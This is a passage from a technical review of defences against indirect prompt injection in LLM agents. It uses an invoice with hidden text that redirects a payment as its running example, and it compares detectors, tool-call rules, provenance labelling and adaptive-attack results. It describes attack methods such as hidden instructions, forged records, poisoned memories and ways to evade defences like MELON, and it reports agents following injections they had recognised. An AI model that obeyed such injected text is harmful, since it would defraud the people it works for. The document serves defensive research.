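A threshold applies only to the version of the detector it was chosen for. Shire and Kim trained the same type of classifier five times, changing only the random starting point, and the threshold that worked best in validation ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. If a supplier updates a detector and the company keeps its old threshold, the detector may start to miss attacks or block harmless text. An auditor therefore needs to record the threshold together with the detector's version.

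### Where to place the detector, and what it should read

A detector that checks only what the user types would examine the clerk's harmless request but not the invoice. The invoice enters at Stage 5, so the detector has to check the tool's result before the client adds it to the next prompt. Retrieved documents and notes from memory need the same check at Stage 3*. For this reason, Chennabasappa and colleagues scan both user messages and tool results with PromptGuard.

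The application also needs a plan for text that the detector flags. In one test, Chen and colleagues replaced each flagged page with a notice and let the agent carry on. This limits the damage, but a blocked page may be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the task. To save time, a developer can run the detector while the model is working, as Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest. The client should then hold back any tool call until the detector finishes, because otherwise a payment may be scheduled before the alert appears.

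The form in which the detector reads a page also matters:

| Form | What it contains | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | The page's source code, including comments and hidden fields | Words inside images |
| Markdown | The wording, with simple marks for headings and links | Colour, position and often hidden elements |
| Accessibility tree | The description of the page that browsers prepare for screen readers | Comments and most styling |
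| Screenshot | What a person would see | Anything hidden from view |

A detector that reads a screenshot can miss an instruction in a hidden field if the agent reads the page's HTML. It is safest to give the detector exactly what the agent will read.

The form of a page affects detection even when the whole injection is preserved. Chen and colleagues made sure every injection was present in all four forms, but detection on Markdown still fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for three subtler types of attack, such as those that give the agent a new role. It fell by only four points for orders to ignore previous instructions. A likely reason is that subtler attacks are harder than blunt orders to recognise from their words alone, so the code showing where they sit on the page helps more. Checking several forms and raising an alert if any looks suspicious catches more attacks, but it also adds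 together the false alarms from each.

For the PDF invoice, the client's extracted text includes the white sentences, but an image of the page does not. A detector that reads only the image would miss the attack, while one that reads only the extracted text would receive the instruction without any sign that someone tried to hide it. A program that compared the two could flag the mismatch without interpreting the sentences, although some harmless PDFs also contain invisible text, such as the searchable layer behind a scanned page.

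## How can an attack be recognised from what the application does?

A company can also detect an attack by checking what the assistant tries to do after reading the invoice. In this case, the model writes two tool calls, one to replace the supplier's account number and one to schedule the payment. The client can hold and check each call between Stages 4 and 5, before anything changes in the accounting system, so an alert at that point can still prevent the loss.

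Researchers have tested most of the methods in this section on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) applications. Its injections appear in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads.

### Rules on tool calls

In the simplest check, an ordinary program applies a list of rules to each tool's name and arguments (the values the model fills in). For the payments assistant, one rule could forbid any change to bank details, so an employee would make any genuine changes. An agent with more varied work needs different rules for each task.

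*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses an LLM to write the rules from the user's request and revise them as the work proceeds. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. One item on the list is posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, so the model proposes rules that let the agent read mail and post to Slack. One of the emails contains an order to forward the inbox to a stranger. Progent blocks any call that the rules don't allow, and they don't allow the agent to send email.

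An attacker might fool the model that writes the rules, so Progent uses a conventional logic program to compare each new set of rules with the old one. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately. Changes that add any permissions need approval, and 6% of changes in the AgentDojo tests did.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept the agent useful. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, later ran Progent on part of AgentDojo with a small open model. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. They then tried to fool the model that writes Progent's rules,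 using injections that presented the malicious action as already authorised. Only 2.6% of these succeeded, though the disguise may also have made the agent less likely to follow the injected instruction. Narisetty and the three colleagues all work for LaunchSafe, which builds defences of this kind.

Rules work less well when the false data is inside a permitted call. When Choi and colleagues tested their forged records (agent data injection) against Progent, 22.2% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 49.1% against an undefended agent. Progent stopped an attack only when a rule happened to restrict the forged value.

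### Comparing an action with the request or a plan

A task-alignment check uses a second model to assess whether a proposed action serves the user's request. The clerk asked the assistant to enter an invoice and prepare a payment, not to change bank details, so the check should flag the change. It would have less basis for flagging it if the clerk had written "deal with this invoice and update our records".

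AlignmentCheck, the judge described in the previous section, only reduced the success rate of forged-data attacks from 49.1% to 45.4%. The agent was still doing what the user had asked, but with false facts. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) adds information about where the facts came from. A classifier uses a record of each call's sources to label the call as allowed, blocked or unclear, and a model judges only the unclear ones. However, Agent-Sentry gets this record by instructing the agent to report the source of each argument. An agent that mistakes a forged record for a real one would probably report the wrong source.

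Another approach compares the agent's actions with a plan it makes before it reads any outside text. For the invoice, the plan might be to open the file, look up the supplier, enter the amount and schedule the payment. A call to change the account number departs from the plan and raises an alert.

A crude version, called a tool filter, asks the model at the start which tools the task needs and removes the others. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested one against four kinds of attack in *MELON*. With GPT-4o, the filter reduced the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 2.3%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 80.4% to 66.0%. With o3-mini, it removed so many tools that the agent completed only 4.1% of its tasks, down from 57.7%.

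Benchmarks can make defences that depend on an initial plan look better than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. All 60 of AgentDyn's own tasks do, and they include helpful instructions from outside, such as a checkout page that tells the visitor to log in first. Defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on these tasks. Progent did too, because accurate rules are harder to write for a larger set of tools. According to *DRIFT* (2025), CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program, completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. *DRIFT* reports that its own system, which lets a second check approve departures from the plan, has the best balance of safety and usefulness on AgentDyn, but Li, Wen and colleagues list it among the defences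 with severe losses.

An attack that forges data can also succeed without changing the plan. One AgentDojo task is to pay a bill stored in a file, and the plan is to read the file and send the money. An attacker who altered the account number in the bill would change neither step. In tests by Choi and colleagues, 40.7% of forged-data attacks succeeded against IsolateGPT, which plans first and then has separate agents carry out the steps.

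### Running the task again without the request

Zhu and colleagues' system, MELON, detects attacks by testing whether the agent would take the same action without the user's request. If it would, the action probably came from the text it read.

Each time the agent is about to act, MELON runs the model a second time. The second run contains everything the tools have returned so far, but a neutral instruction replaces the user's request. It tells the model to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. MELON doesn't execute the resulting tool calls. It stores them in a list, H, and compares them with the calls, C, that the agent has just proposed in the real run:

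alert if sim(c, h) > 0.8 for any c in C and any h in H

To compute the similarity, sim, MELON converts each tool call into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It keeps the earlier masked calls because the real agent may finish the user's task before it starts the attacker's. A tool call in the masked run alone does not trigger an alert, because many injections fail to influence the real agent, and stopping the agent in those cases would interrupt harmless work.

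In the invoice case, the masked run would probably produce a call to change the account number, because the white text contains an instruction to change it. The real run produces the same call, so MELON raises an alert before the client executes it.

With GPT-4o, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.2%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 80.4% to 68.0% and the number of model calls doubled. MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alerts point to real risks, but a company that asks for such work would still have to deal with the alerts. Invoices could cause the same problem, because nearly every invoice is a request for payment. The masked run might schedule the payment too, and the legitimate call would then match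 it and trigger an alert.

These tests used four fixed styles of attack. An attacker who knew the method could write an instruction that applies only "if you have been asked to enter this invoice". The masked run contains no such request, so it might produce no matching call. Forged data could also go undetected, because it need not contain an instruction for the masked run to follow.

### Decoys

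A decoy is a tool, record or credential that no legitimate task needs, so any attempt to use one raises an alert. A company might give the assistant a fake tool called "export all suppliers", or store a fake password in a shared folder. False alarms should be rare, but an agent may read the fake password while searching the whole folder for a legitimate task, so only using the password, not reading it, should trigger the alert.

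Munirathinam built a detector based on decoy tools and checked it with 20 small software tests, which show that the code works but don't measure how often it detects attacks. Decoys work best against attackers who explore. The invoice attack needs only one real tool, so it would not touch a decoy. A decoy password can also raise its alert too late, because the attacker has already copied the folder by the time someone uses the password from outside the company.

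### Provenance tracking

Provenance tracking records where each piece of text came from and raises an alert when untrusted text influences a high-impact action. It does not have to judge whether the text looks like an attack. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built on this principle at Microsoft.

#### How labels combine

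Every piece of data gets a label, T for trusted or U for untrusted. The user's request is normally T. Tools label what they return, if possible field by field, so an email's sender address can be T while its body is U. When the application mixes data, the result takes the less trusted label. With ⊔ as the sign for combining labels:

T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its prompt, because nobody can tell reliably which passages influenced it. For a tool call that the model makes in context c with arguments a₁ to aₙ, the label ℓ is:

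ℓ(call) = ℓ(c) ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ)

The basic rule is to block the call, or raise an alert, if the action is high-impact and ℓ(call) = U.

FIDES uses a second label, for secrecy, that lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. A call that sends the summary to Dev breaks the rule even if no untrusted text was involved.

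#### The invoice with labels

With the basic rule, the invoice case looks like this:

| Item | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request | T | |
| The supplier's record, with the account on file | T | |
| All text from the PDF, including the white sentences | U | |
| The prompt once it contains the PDF | T ⊔ U = U | Later tool calls are U |
| Call to change the account number | U | Alert |
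| Call to schedule the payment | U | Alert |

The rule catches the attack, but the alert on the payment would also go off for every legitimate invoice. FIDES avoids this by keeping untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The client stores the PDF's text in a variable, and the planning model receives only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the amount and due date from the text. Willison proposed this arrangement, called the dual-LLM pattern, in 2023. The returned values are still U, but the company can set a rule for each argument, so that the supplier and account number must be T while the amount and date may be U.

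The planning model has not read the white sentences, so it proposes only the payment to the account on file, and the call is allowed. If the model opens the variable, its context is labelled U, and any later attempt to change the bank details raises an alert. A note forged to look as if it came from the accounting system is treated the same way, because the label depends on the text's source, not its content. A genuine change of bank also raises an alert until an employee rings the supplier and marks the new account number as trusted. The attacker can still inflate the amount, so the company needs a separate rule that compares the amount with the purchase order.

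CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is stricter than FIDES. Its planning model writes the whole plan as a program from the user's request, and that plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES can let the planning model learn a single yes or no from untrusted text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker can influence that answer but can't use it to pass instructions to the planning model.

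#### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an undefended agent on AgentDojo and none against FIDES. The count leaves out attacks that only altered text. The labels also had an advantage that a company would lack, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly those fields that the benchmark's attacks used. The cost appears in the percentage of ordinary tasks that an agent running GPT-4o completed:

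| Defence | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and the basic rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Banking scores fall because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the rules are meant to prevent. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o handling variables badly. FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68% with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, so the loss should be smaller with current models.

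According to its developers' own figures, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. Choi and colleagues found that 23.1% of forged-data attacks succeeded in CaMeL's normal setting, because a programming error dropped the label whenever the second model extracted a value. The strict setting stopped all of these attacks, but CaMeL then completed far fewer tasks, as an earlier section described.

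If the system asks a person to approve a doubtful call instead of blocking it, each request during harmless work is a false alarm. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted these requests across the AgentDojo tasks that o3-mini completed. On average, a run of the benchmark needed 48.2 approvals when the agent asked before every high-impact action, 32.4 with basic label checks and 18.8 with FIDES. Their system, PRUDENTIA, gives the planning model the labels and rules so it can look for a plan that needs no approval. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 and completed 75.7%.

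PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to approve a document once, instead of each action based on it, so a to-do list with ten items needs one approval rather than ten. But if the user approves a poisoned document, the attacker's instructions become trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing users the data's label and origin, which an attacker can't alter. Users could then check the origin when an agent justifies its request with forged facts.

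#### Where labels fail

Labels tend to spread until almost everything is labelled U, which is called label creep. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a call and drops the labels of the others. It removed more creep than most rival methods, and none of 34 attack calls passed a FIDES-style rule. But a wrong estimate could drop the one label that mattered, so a developer who uses it gets a measured error rate instead of a strict guarantee.

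Labels can also disappear when a model paraphrases or combines text, because a system that traces text by matching words may fail to match the new wording. *AGATE* (2026) found that such checks work poorly when the agent rewrites a value or has a good reason to reuse outside content. The payments assistant could cause the first problem by reformatting an account number and the second by copying the correct amount from the invoice.

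Agents can lose labels when they pass instructions to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL protected each agent separately. A coordinating agent copied text from a website into its instructions to a Slack agent, which treated the instructions as trusted. Every successful attack worked this way. When the researchers sent outside data through a separate channel between the agents, they saw no successful attacks.

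Someone also has to assign the first label correctly. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a user may paste in text from a stranger, which the system then treats as the user's own, and that FIDES treats anything left unlabelled as trusted. A company could reverse that default, but it would get more false alarms.

### Attacks that only change the answer

An attacker can make an agent write a misleading summary without causing a suspicious tool call. Of 66 attacks that MELON missed in one analysis, 48 worked through the agent's answer, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies the same gap in Progent. Hiding untrusted text from the planning model doesn't close the gap either, because an instruction in an email can still make the model that reads the text write an empty summary.

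*SPA* (2026) treats displaying text to the user as an action and checks the text's labels. If an item fails the check, the rest of the plan can still run. The check matters for secrecy because EchoLeak leaked data through an image in the displayed answer. It is harder to use against misleading text, because any summary of outside email is untrusted and a strict rule would withhold nearly all such summaries. The application could instead show the origin of each statement, which would help a manager decide what to verify but would not reveal which statement is false.

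### Signals across sessions

Some attacks are noticeable only when someone compares many requests. An attacker may need several attempts to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A company that responds to the first few failed attempts can therefore avoid much of the risk.

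Munirathinam's tracker keeps a running average of each source's suspicion scores and becomes stricter with a source that repeatedly comes close to the threshold. In a test, ten near misses led it to block a later text that it would normally have let through. An attacker can avoid the tracker by sending each attempt from a new address. Failed calls are also common without an attack. Kolluri and colleagues found that in most of their unsuccessful runs, all of them harmless, the agent kept repeating calls that the rules did not allow. A burst of failures is stronger evidence of an attack if all of them follow text from the same sender or document.

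To find such a document, Zhang and colleagues recommend recording which documents the application retrieves, how high they rank and a digital fingerprint of each passage. An analyst can then look for a document that keeps appearing shortly before violations. The analyst should compare rates rather than raw counts, because a document used in most sessions, such as a company's payment policy, might also appear before most violations. If 1% of all sessions contain a blocked call, but six of the 40 sessions that used a certain supplier's PDF do, or 15%, the PDF is worth examining.

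Zhang and colleagues also suggest watching for sudden edits to documents and for documents that rank highly in unrelated sessions, which may mean that someone wrote them to match as many searches as possible. They don't measure how well these signals work. The comparison of rates can reveal an attack only after several violations, so it can protect later users but not the first victims.

Stored memory can separate an attack from its effect by weeks. Suppose the assistant reads a forged confirmation in an invoice and saves a note that the supplier's new account is verified. A month later, in a new session, it finds the note and treats it as its own earlier work. A system that labels only the current session would count the note as trusted. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) therefore specifies that every stored memory, file and setting should keep a list of its sources, which any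 text derived from it should inherit. The design has a mathematical proof but no measured results.

An attacker must not be able to set a memory's source field or trust label. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), researchers planted false memories that listed the agent itself as the source and carried the trust label "verified", and simple provenance checks accepted them. The program that stores the memory should set both fields from its own record of where the text came from.

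An alert about a poisoned memory may come after other sessions have used the memory. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends version histories, expiry dates and a way to restore earlier states, but warns that removal becomes harder once the memory has reached other agents. In the invoice case, deleting the false note would not restore the old account number or recover a payment. The company would also have to find every session that read the note and check what the assistant did next.

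## How accurate are the detectors?

Someone has to look into every alert, so a detector helps only if enough of its alerts are real attacks. Few published tests directly measure this share, called precision. Most report the false-positive rate and the true-positive rate, or recall, which is the share of attacks that a detector flags. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks. If attacks are rare, almost all of a detector's alerts can be false even when its recall is high and its false-positive rate is low.

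### A million pages and 100 attacks

Suppose a company's agents read a million web pages in a year, and 100 of those pages contain an attack. The 100 is an assumption, because there seems to be no reliable public figure for the base rate. Suppose also that the company screens the pages with BrowseSafe-Guard, and that it makes errors at the same rates as on Chen and colleagues' HTML test pages.

On those pages its accuracy was 98.30% and its false-positive rate 1.35%. Half of the test pages contained an attack, so accuracy was the average of recall and the share of clean pages that the detector correctly let through. Recall follows from that:

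0.9830 = ½ × [recall + (1 − 0.0135)]

recall = 2 × 0.9830 − 0.9865 = 0.9795

The detector would catch 98 of the 100 attacks. It would also flag 1.35% of the 999,900 clean pages, or about 13,500:

precision = 98 / (98 + 13,500) ≈ 0.7%

Only one alert in 139 would be real. An analyst who spent five minutes on each alert would need more than 1,100 hours to find the 98 attacks. The same calculation for other detectors gives these results:

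| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.35% | 98 | 13,500 | 0.7% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, stricter threshold | 97% | 0.83% | 97 | 8,300 | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.03% | 80 | 40,300 | 0.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% | 14.32% | 97 | 143,000 | 0.07% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.41% | 11 | 14,100 | 0.08% |

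For half of the alerts to be real, BrowseSafe-Guard would need a false-positive rate of about 0.01% (98 in 999,900), roughly 1/140 of the measured rate. Chen and colleagues' test set had 9,175 clean pages, which is too few to confirm such a rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean pages, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, so confirming a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean pages with no false alarms.

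A detector's precision falls sharply as attacks become rarer. Shire and Kim calculated that the precision of a DeBERTa classifier they had trained was 89% when one input in ten was an attack, 43% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in a thousand. They also cite Jacob and colleagues, who argue that a detector needs a very low false-positive rate to be usable in practice, because harmless traffic far outnumbers attacks.

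Researchers often summarise a detector by its F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, calculated on test sets in which about half of the texts are attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard's F1 score on HTML was 98.3%. In the example with 100 attacks, it would be about 1.4%, even though the detector's error rates would be the same.

### The BrowseSafe++ results

Chen and colleagues compared BrowseSafe-Guard with sixteen other models on 9,175 of the benchmark's 38,675 page pairs, which they had kept out of the training data. The other models judged each page without knowing the user's task. GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 score of the sixteen, between 91% and 92% on each form of text, but it flagged about one clean page in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged far fewer clean pages but missed about a fifth of the attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was barely usable as a detector, since it flagged two-thirds of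 the clean HTML pages.

A page's format can affect accuracy as much as the choice of detector. BrowseSafe-Guard flagged 7.40% of clean pages in Markdown, which would mean 74,000 false alerts in the example instead of 13,500. The version that reads screenshots flagged 6.08% of clean pages.

BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because it was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same benchmark, while the other models had only their instructions. Some of the researchers work for Perplexity, the company whose browser agent supplied most of the attacks. The recall figures are probably too high for every detector, because the benchmark included a page only if most models on a panel recognised the attack. GPT-5.5 was on that panel, and it detected about 98% of the attacks on HTML pages that it had helped to select.

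#### A glimpse of a detector in ordinary use

Chen and colleagues started from pages that a browser agent had read while working for real users, so their data give a little evidence of how a detector performs outside a test. After removing duplicates, they had 1.09 million candidate pages, and the panel judged that 58,036 of them (5.3%) contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent.

The 5.3% figure combines candidates from two sources, so it isn't the precision of the agent's own classifier. The classifier flagged about 603,000 of the original candidates, and the rest came from a pattern search capped at 3,000 pages a day. Chen and colleagues don't give separate results for the two groups. The panel could also be wrong, because it consisted of models.

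Even if every confirmed page had come from the classifier, the panel would have agreed with only about one in ten of its alerts. Recall is unknown because nobody examined the pages that neither method flagged. The base rate is also unknown, because Chen and colleagues don't say how many pages the agent read in total.

#### Models that recognise an attack and follow it anyway

Models often follow injections that they can recognise. When Chen and colleagues ran fifteen of the models as agents, they followed injections in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these cases (74%), the same model flagged the page in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged about 98% of the attacked Markdown pages, yet it both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of the pages. The figure was 15.8% for Opus 5.5, 2.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. A company therefore can't use a model's detection score to predict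 how it will behave as an agent.

These rates overstate the harm because the test counted the agent as following an injection even if it only adopted a requested tone or attempted a matching tool call. The agent was also instructed to finish the work without pausing for confirmation. When Chen and colleagues later counted only attacks that fully achieved their goal, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 on about 2% of tasks.

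### False alarms on harmless text that resembles an attack

People who write about computer security use many of the same words as attackers. To measure how this affects detectors, Shire and Kim assembled 1,472 harmless prompts on subjects such as security, system prompts and the behaviour of models. They took 872 from public collections and wrote the other 600 to be as confusing as possible. Two people independently checked the labels of 200 prompts and disagreed on only one, so mislabelled attacks can't explain much of the results below.

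The DeBERTa classifier flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections, and 48% of those written to confuse it. Raising the threshold would not have helped much, because the classifier scored 32% of the harmless prompts at 0.9 or more out of 1 in one training run. At thresholds that kept the F1 score at 95% or above, it still flagged at least 23% of the public prompts on average. Simple keyword rules caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test and flagged 23% of the harmless security-related prompts.

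Formatting caused more false alarms. When Shire and Kim put some of these harmless prompts inside JSON, a format many tools use for their results, the classifier flagged 72% of them. With a prefix that looked like an official instruction, it flagged 92%. An agent that reads support tickets for an IT department could encounter such text every day.

Unusual vocabulary can also confuse a detector, though an accounts department would see less of it. A smaller classifier that Shire and Kim trained flagged 25% of harmless passages from European court cases, although the rate varied widely between training runs. The same classifier caught only 44% of attacks written in the language of programming. If a company's assistant reads contracts as well as invoices, the detector's error rates are likely to differ between the two.

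Shire and Kim warn that their rates describe how detectors react to difficult text and don't predict the false-positive rate in ordinary use. That rate depends on how much difficult text a company handles. If 2% of its harmless documents resembled the public security-related prompts and the rest resembled the ordinary ones, the DeBERTa classifier's overall false-positive rate would be about 1.8%, and a third of the false alarms would come from that 2%.

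### Why scores fall on unfamiliar collections

Fomin, of the security company Zenity, measured how much a detector's score depends on being tested on familiar material. The study used about 105,000 texts from 18 public collections, and its main detector was a probe that reads the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B.

Fomin first tested the probe in the usual way, by mixing all the collections, training on part of the mixture and testing on the rest. The probe's AUC was 0.996. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fomin then trained the probe on all the collections except one, tested it on the missing one, and repeated this for each collection. In this leave-one-dataset-out test, the AUC fell to 0.912, which means the share of pairs in which the harmless text scored higher rose from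 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other language models, the AUC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

Detection rates varied widely between collections. When Fomin left out a collection of attacks hidden in tool results, the probe still caught 99% of them. It caught 71% of the attacks in a collection of injected emails and 43% of the requests in one collection of harmful requests. Results also varied between models. A probe on a small Qwen model caught none of the attacks in tool results, although the Llama probe had caught nearly all of them. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap. A buyer's own invoices are in effect another left-out collection, so the supplier's test score may be a poor guide to how well the detector will work on them.

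#### Opposite failures of ready-made classifiers

Fomin also tested two ready-made classifiers, one from ProtectAI and one from Deepset. ProtectAI's flagged only 4.2% of harmless texts but caught just 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's caught more than 99.9% of those injections but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. In an accounts department, ProtectAI's classifier would miss most attacks like the one in the invoice case, while Deepset's would force the department to stop most of its work.

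*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on what a web agent reads as it works, using 817 observations of pages with an attack and 109 of pages without one. The attacks came from an automated program for testing agents and were not designed to evade the detectors. DataSentinel caught 32% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 5.5%. Meta's first PromptGuard caught 22%, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%, and Llama Guard 4, a more general safety classifier from Meta, caught 14% with no false positives. ProtectAI's classifier caught about 90% but also flagged 98% of the clean observations, so its alerts were useless.

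These numbers are imprecise. Syros and colleagues made the 817 observations by inserting 79 attacks into 31 page contexts, so many of them are near copies of each other. Llama Guard 4 had no false positives in 109 observations, but its true false-positive rate could still be almost 3%, which would mean more than 27,000 false alerts in the million-page example. The surrounding page also strongly affected detection. When the detectors read the attacks on their own, Llama Guard 4 caught 59% of them and DataSentinel caught only 1%.

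The tests have two products in common, ProtectAI's second classifier and Meta's PromptGuard 2. Their results show how little one published score can reveal:

| Test | ProtectAI: attacks caught | ProtectAI: harmless flagged | PromptGuard 2: attacks caught | PromptGuard 2: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shire and Kim, ordinary prompts | 86% | about 5% | 37% | under 1% |
| Shire and Kim, harmless security-related prompts | no attacks in set | 22% | no attacks in set | 15% |
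| Fomin, indirect injections and harmless texts | 8% | 4% | 37% | 0.4% |
| Syros and colleagues, web agent observations | 90% | 98% | 3% | 3% |

PromptGuard 2 is the more consistent of the two detectors. It usually misses about two-thirds of attacks and rarely raises a false alarm on ordinary text, which fits Meta's decision to limit it to explicit jailbreak techniques. But on the attacks that Syros and colleagues used, it did no better than chance.

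#### How the wording of a judge's instructions changes the result

When a general-purpose model acts as a judge, its accuracy depends on its instructions as well as its training. Fomin gave Llama 3.1 8B four versions of the instructions and tested each on 10,054 texts. With the plainest version, the model caught 11% of indirect injections and flagged 1.4% of harmless texts. With three worked examples, it caught 46% and flagged 3.5%. When told to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% of the injections but also flagged 18.9% of harmless texts. In one collection, it flagged 91% of the harmless emails, which is too many for an assistant whose main job is reading email.

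Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so stronger models may be less sensitive, but they are unlikely to be immune. While building their benchmark, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to check that the clean copies of the pages were clean. When later given the detection policy, the same model flagged 21 to 28% of them. A supplier that edits a judge's instructions is in practice changing the detector, even if the model stays the same.

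### What happens when attackers adapt

All these detection tests used fixed attacks, but a real attacker can try something else when an attack fails. Chen and colleagues simulated such an attacker against seven agents on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts at each. The original injections, without changes, succeeded on 0.5 to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could revise them, it succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79 to 95% against the other five agents. A company that tests its assistant only with fixed attacks could therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

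Attacks that had to change something, such as a record, were harder than those that only had to alter the agent's answer. The harder attacks succeeded on 8% of the relevant tasks against Sonnet 5, 29% against GPT-5.5, and 59 to 91% against the other models. The simulated attacker could repeat a task freely and observe how the agent reacted, so the highest rates are most realistic for a widely sold assistant that an attacker can buy and practise on.

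Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with BrowseSafe-Guard checking each page before an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could read it:

| Result | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack succeeds | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack succeeds within 8 attempts | 79% | 60% |
| Attack succeeds within 64 attempts | 94% | 84% |
| Agent completes ordinary tasks on clean pages | 98% | 91% |

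The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original attacks, but the share of tasks on which those attacks succeeded fell by only about two-thirds. Losses fall by less than the share of attacks caught if the missed attacks are more likely to work, or if a blocked page already serves the attacker's purpose. Against an attacker with 64 attempts, the detector made little difference to the final result, but it raised the average number of attempts from 10 to 17, which would give a company more failures to notice.

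Users would rarely have noticed the successful attacks. In 182 of the 194 that changed something despite the detector, the agent also completed the user's task, as the assistant does in the invoice case.

Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues, who in 2025 bypassed twelve other recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting their attacks.

Attacks also change even when nobody is trying to evade a particular detector. Chen and colleagues classified real injections by type, position on the page and goal, and found 133 combinations between January and September 2026 that had not appeared in the last four months of 2025. Attacks that give the agent a new role grew from 21% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. This is one of the types that detectors recognise less often in Markdown, so a detector could become less accurate even if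 its software stays the same.

### Which decisions a score can support

A detector score can be a good reason to add a check. Suppose that in one year 1,000 documents lead the payments assistant to propose a change of bank details, and that ten of them are attacks. With BrowseSafe-Guard's error rates on HTML, the detector would produce about ten real alerts and 13 false ones. About four in ten alerts would be correct, compared with one in 139 on all web pages, because attacks are a hundred times more common among these documents. The company could send those 23 cases to its security staff, who could also examine other documents from the same senders.

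A low score is a poor reason to remove a check. An employee should still ring the supplier about all 1,000 changes, because a low score means only that the text doesn't resemble the attacks the detector can recognise. PromptGuard 2 caught none of the forged records in Choi and colleagues' paper, so a low score from it would be no evidence that such an attack was absent.

Whether the application should block flagged text automatically depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A research agent that skips one web page in a hundred can usually find the information elsewhere. If the payments assistant rejects one invoice in a hundred, somebody has to process those invoices by hand or the suppliers won't be paid on time.

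The best argument for running a text detector is its low cost. At the price Chen and colleagues give, BrowseSafe-Guard could check a million HTML pages for about $180. A more expensive model could then examine only the 13,600 flagged pages. If the second model had the same error rates but made its mistakes on unrelated pages, raising an alert only when both models flagged a page would leave about 96 real alerts and 180 false ones, so about a third of the alerts would be real. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two detectors will often make the same mistake. Shire and Kim found that several detectors perform poorly on the same security-related text.

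Pairing a detector that scans the invoice text with a rule that flags changes to bank details should help more than pairing two text detectors, because the detector and the rule use different evidence and so are less likely to fail together. An alert from either could start an investigation, and alerts from both could stop the payment until someone has phoned the supplier.

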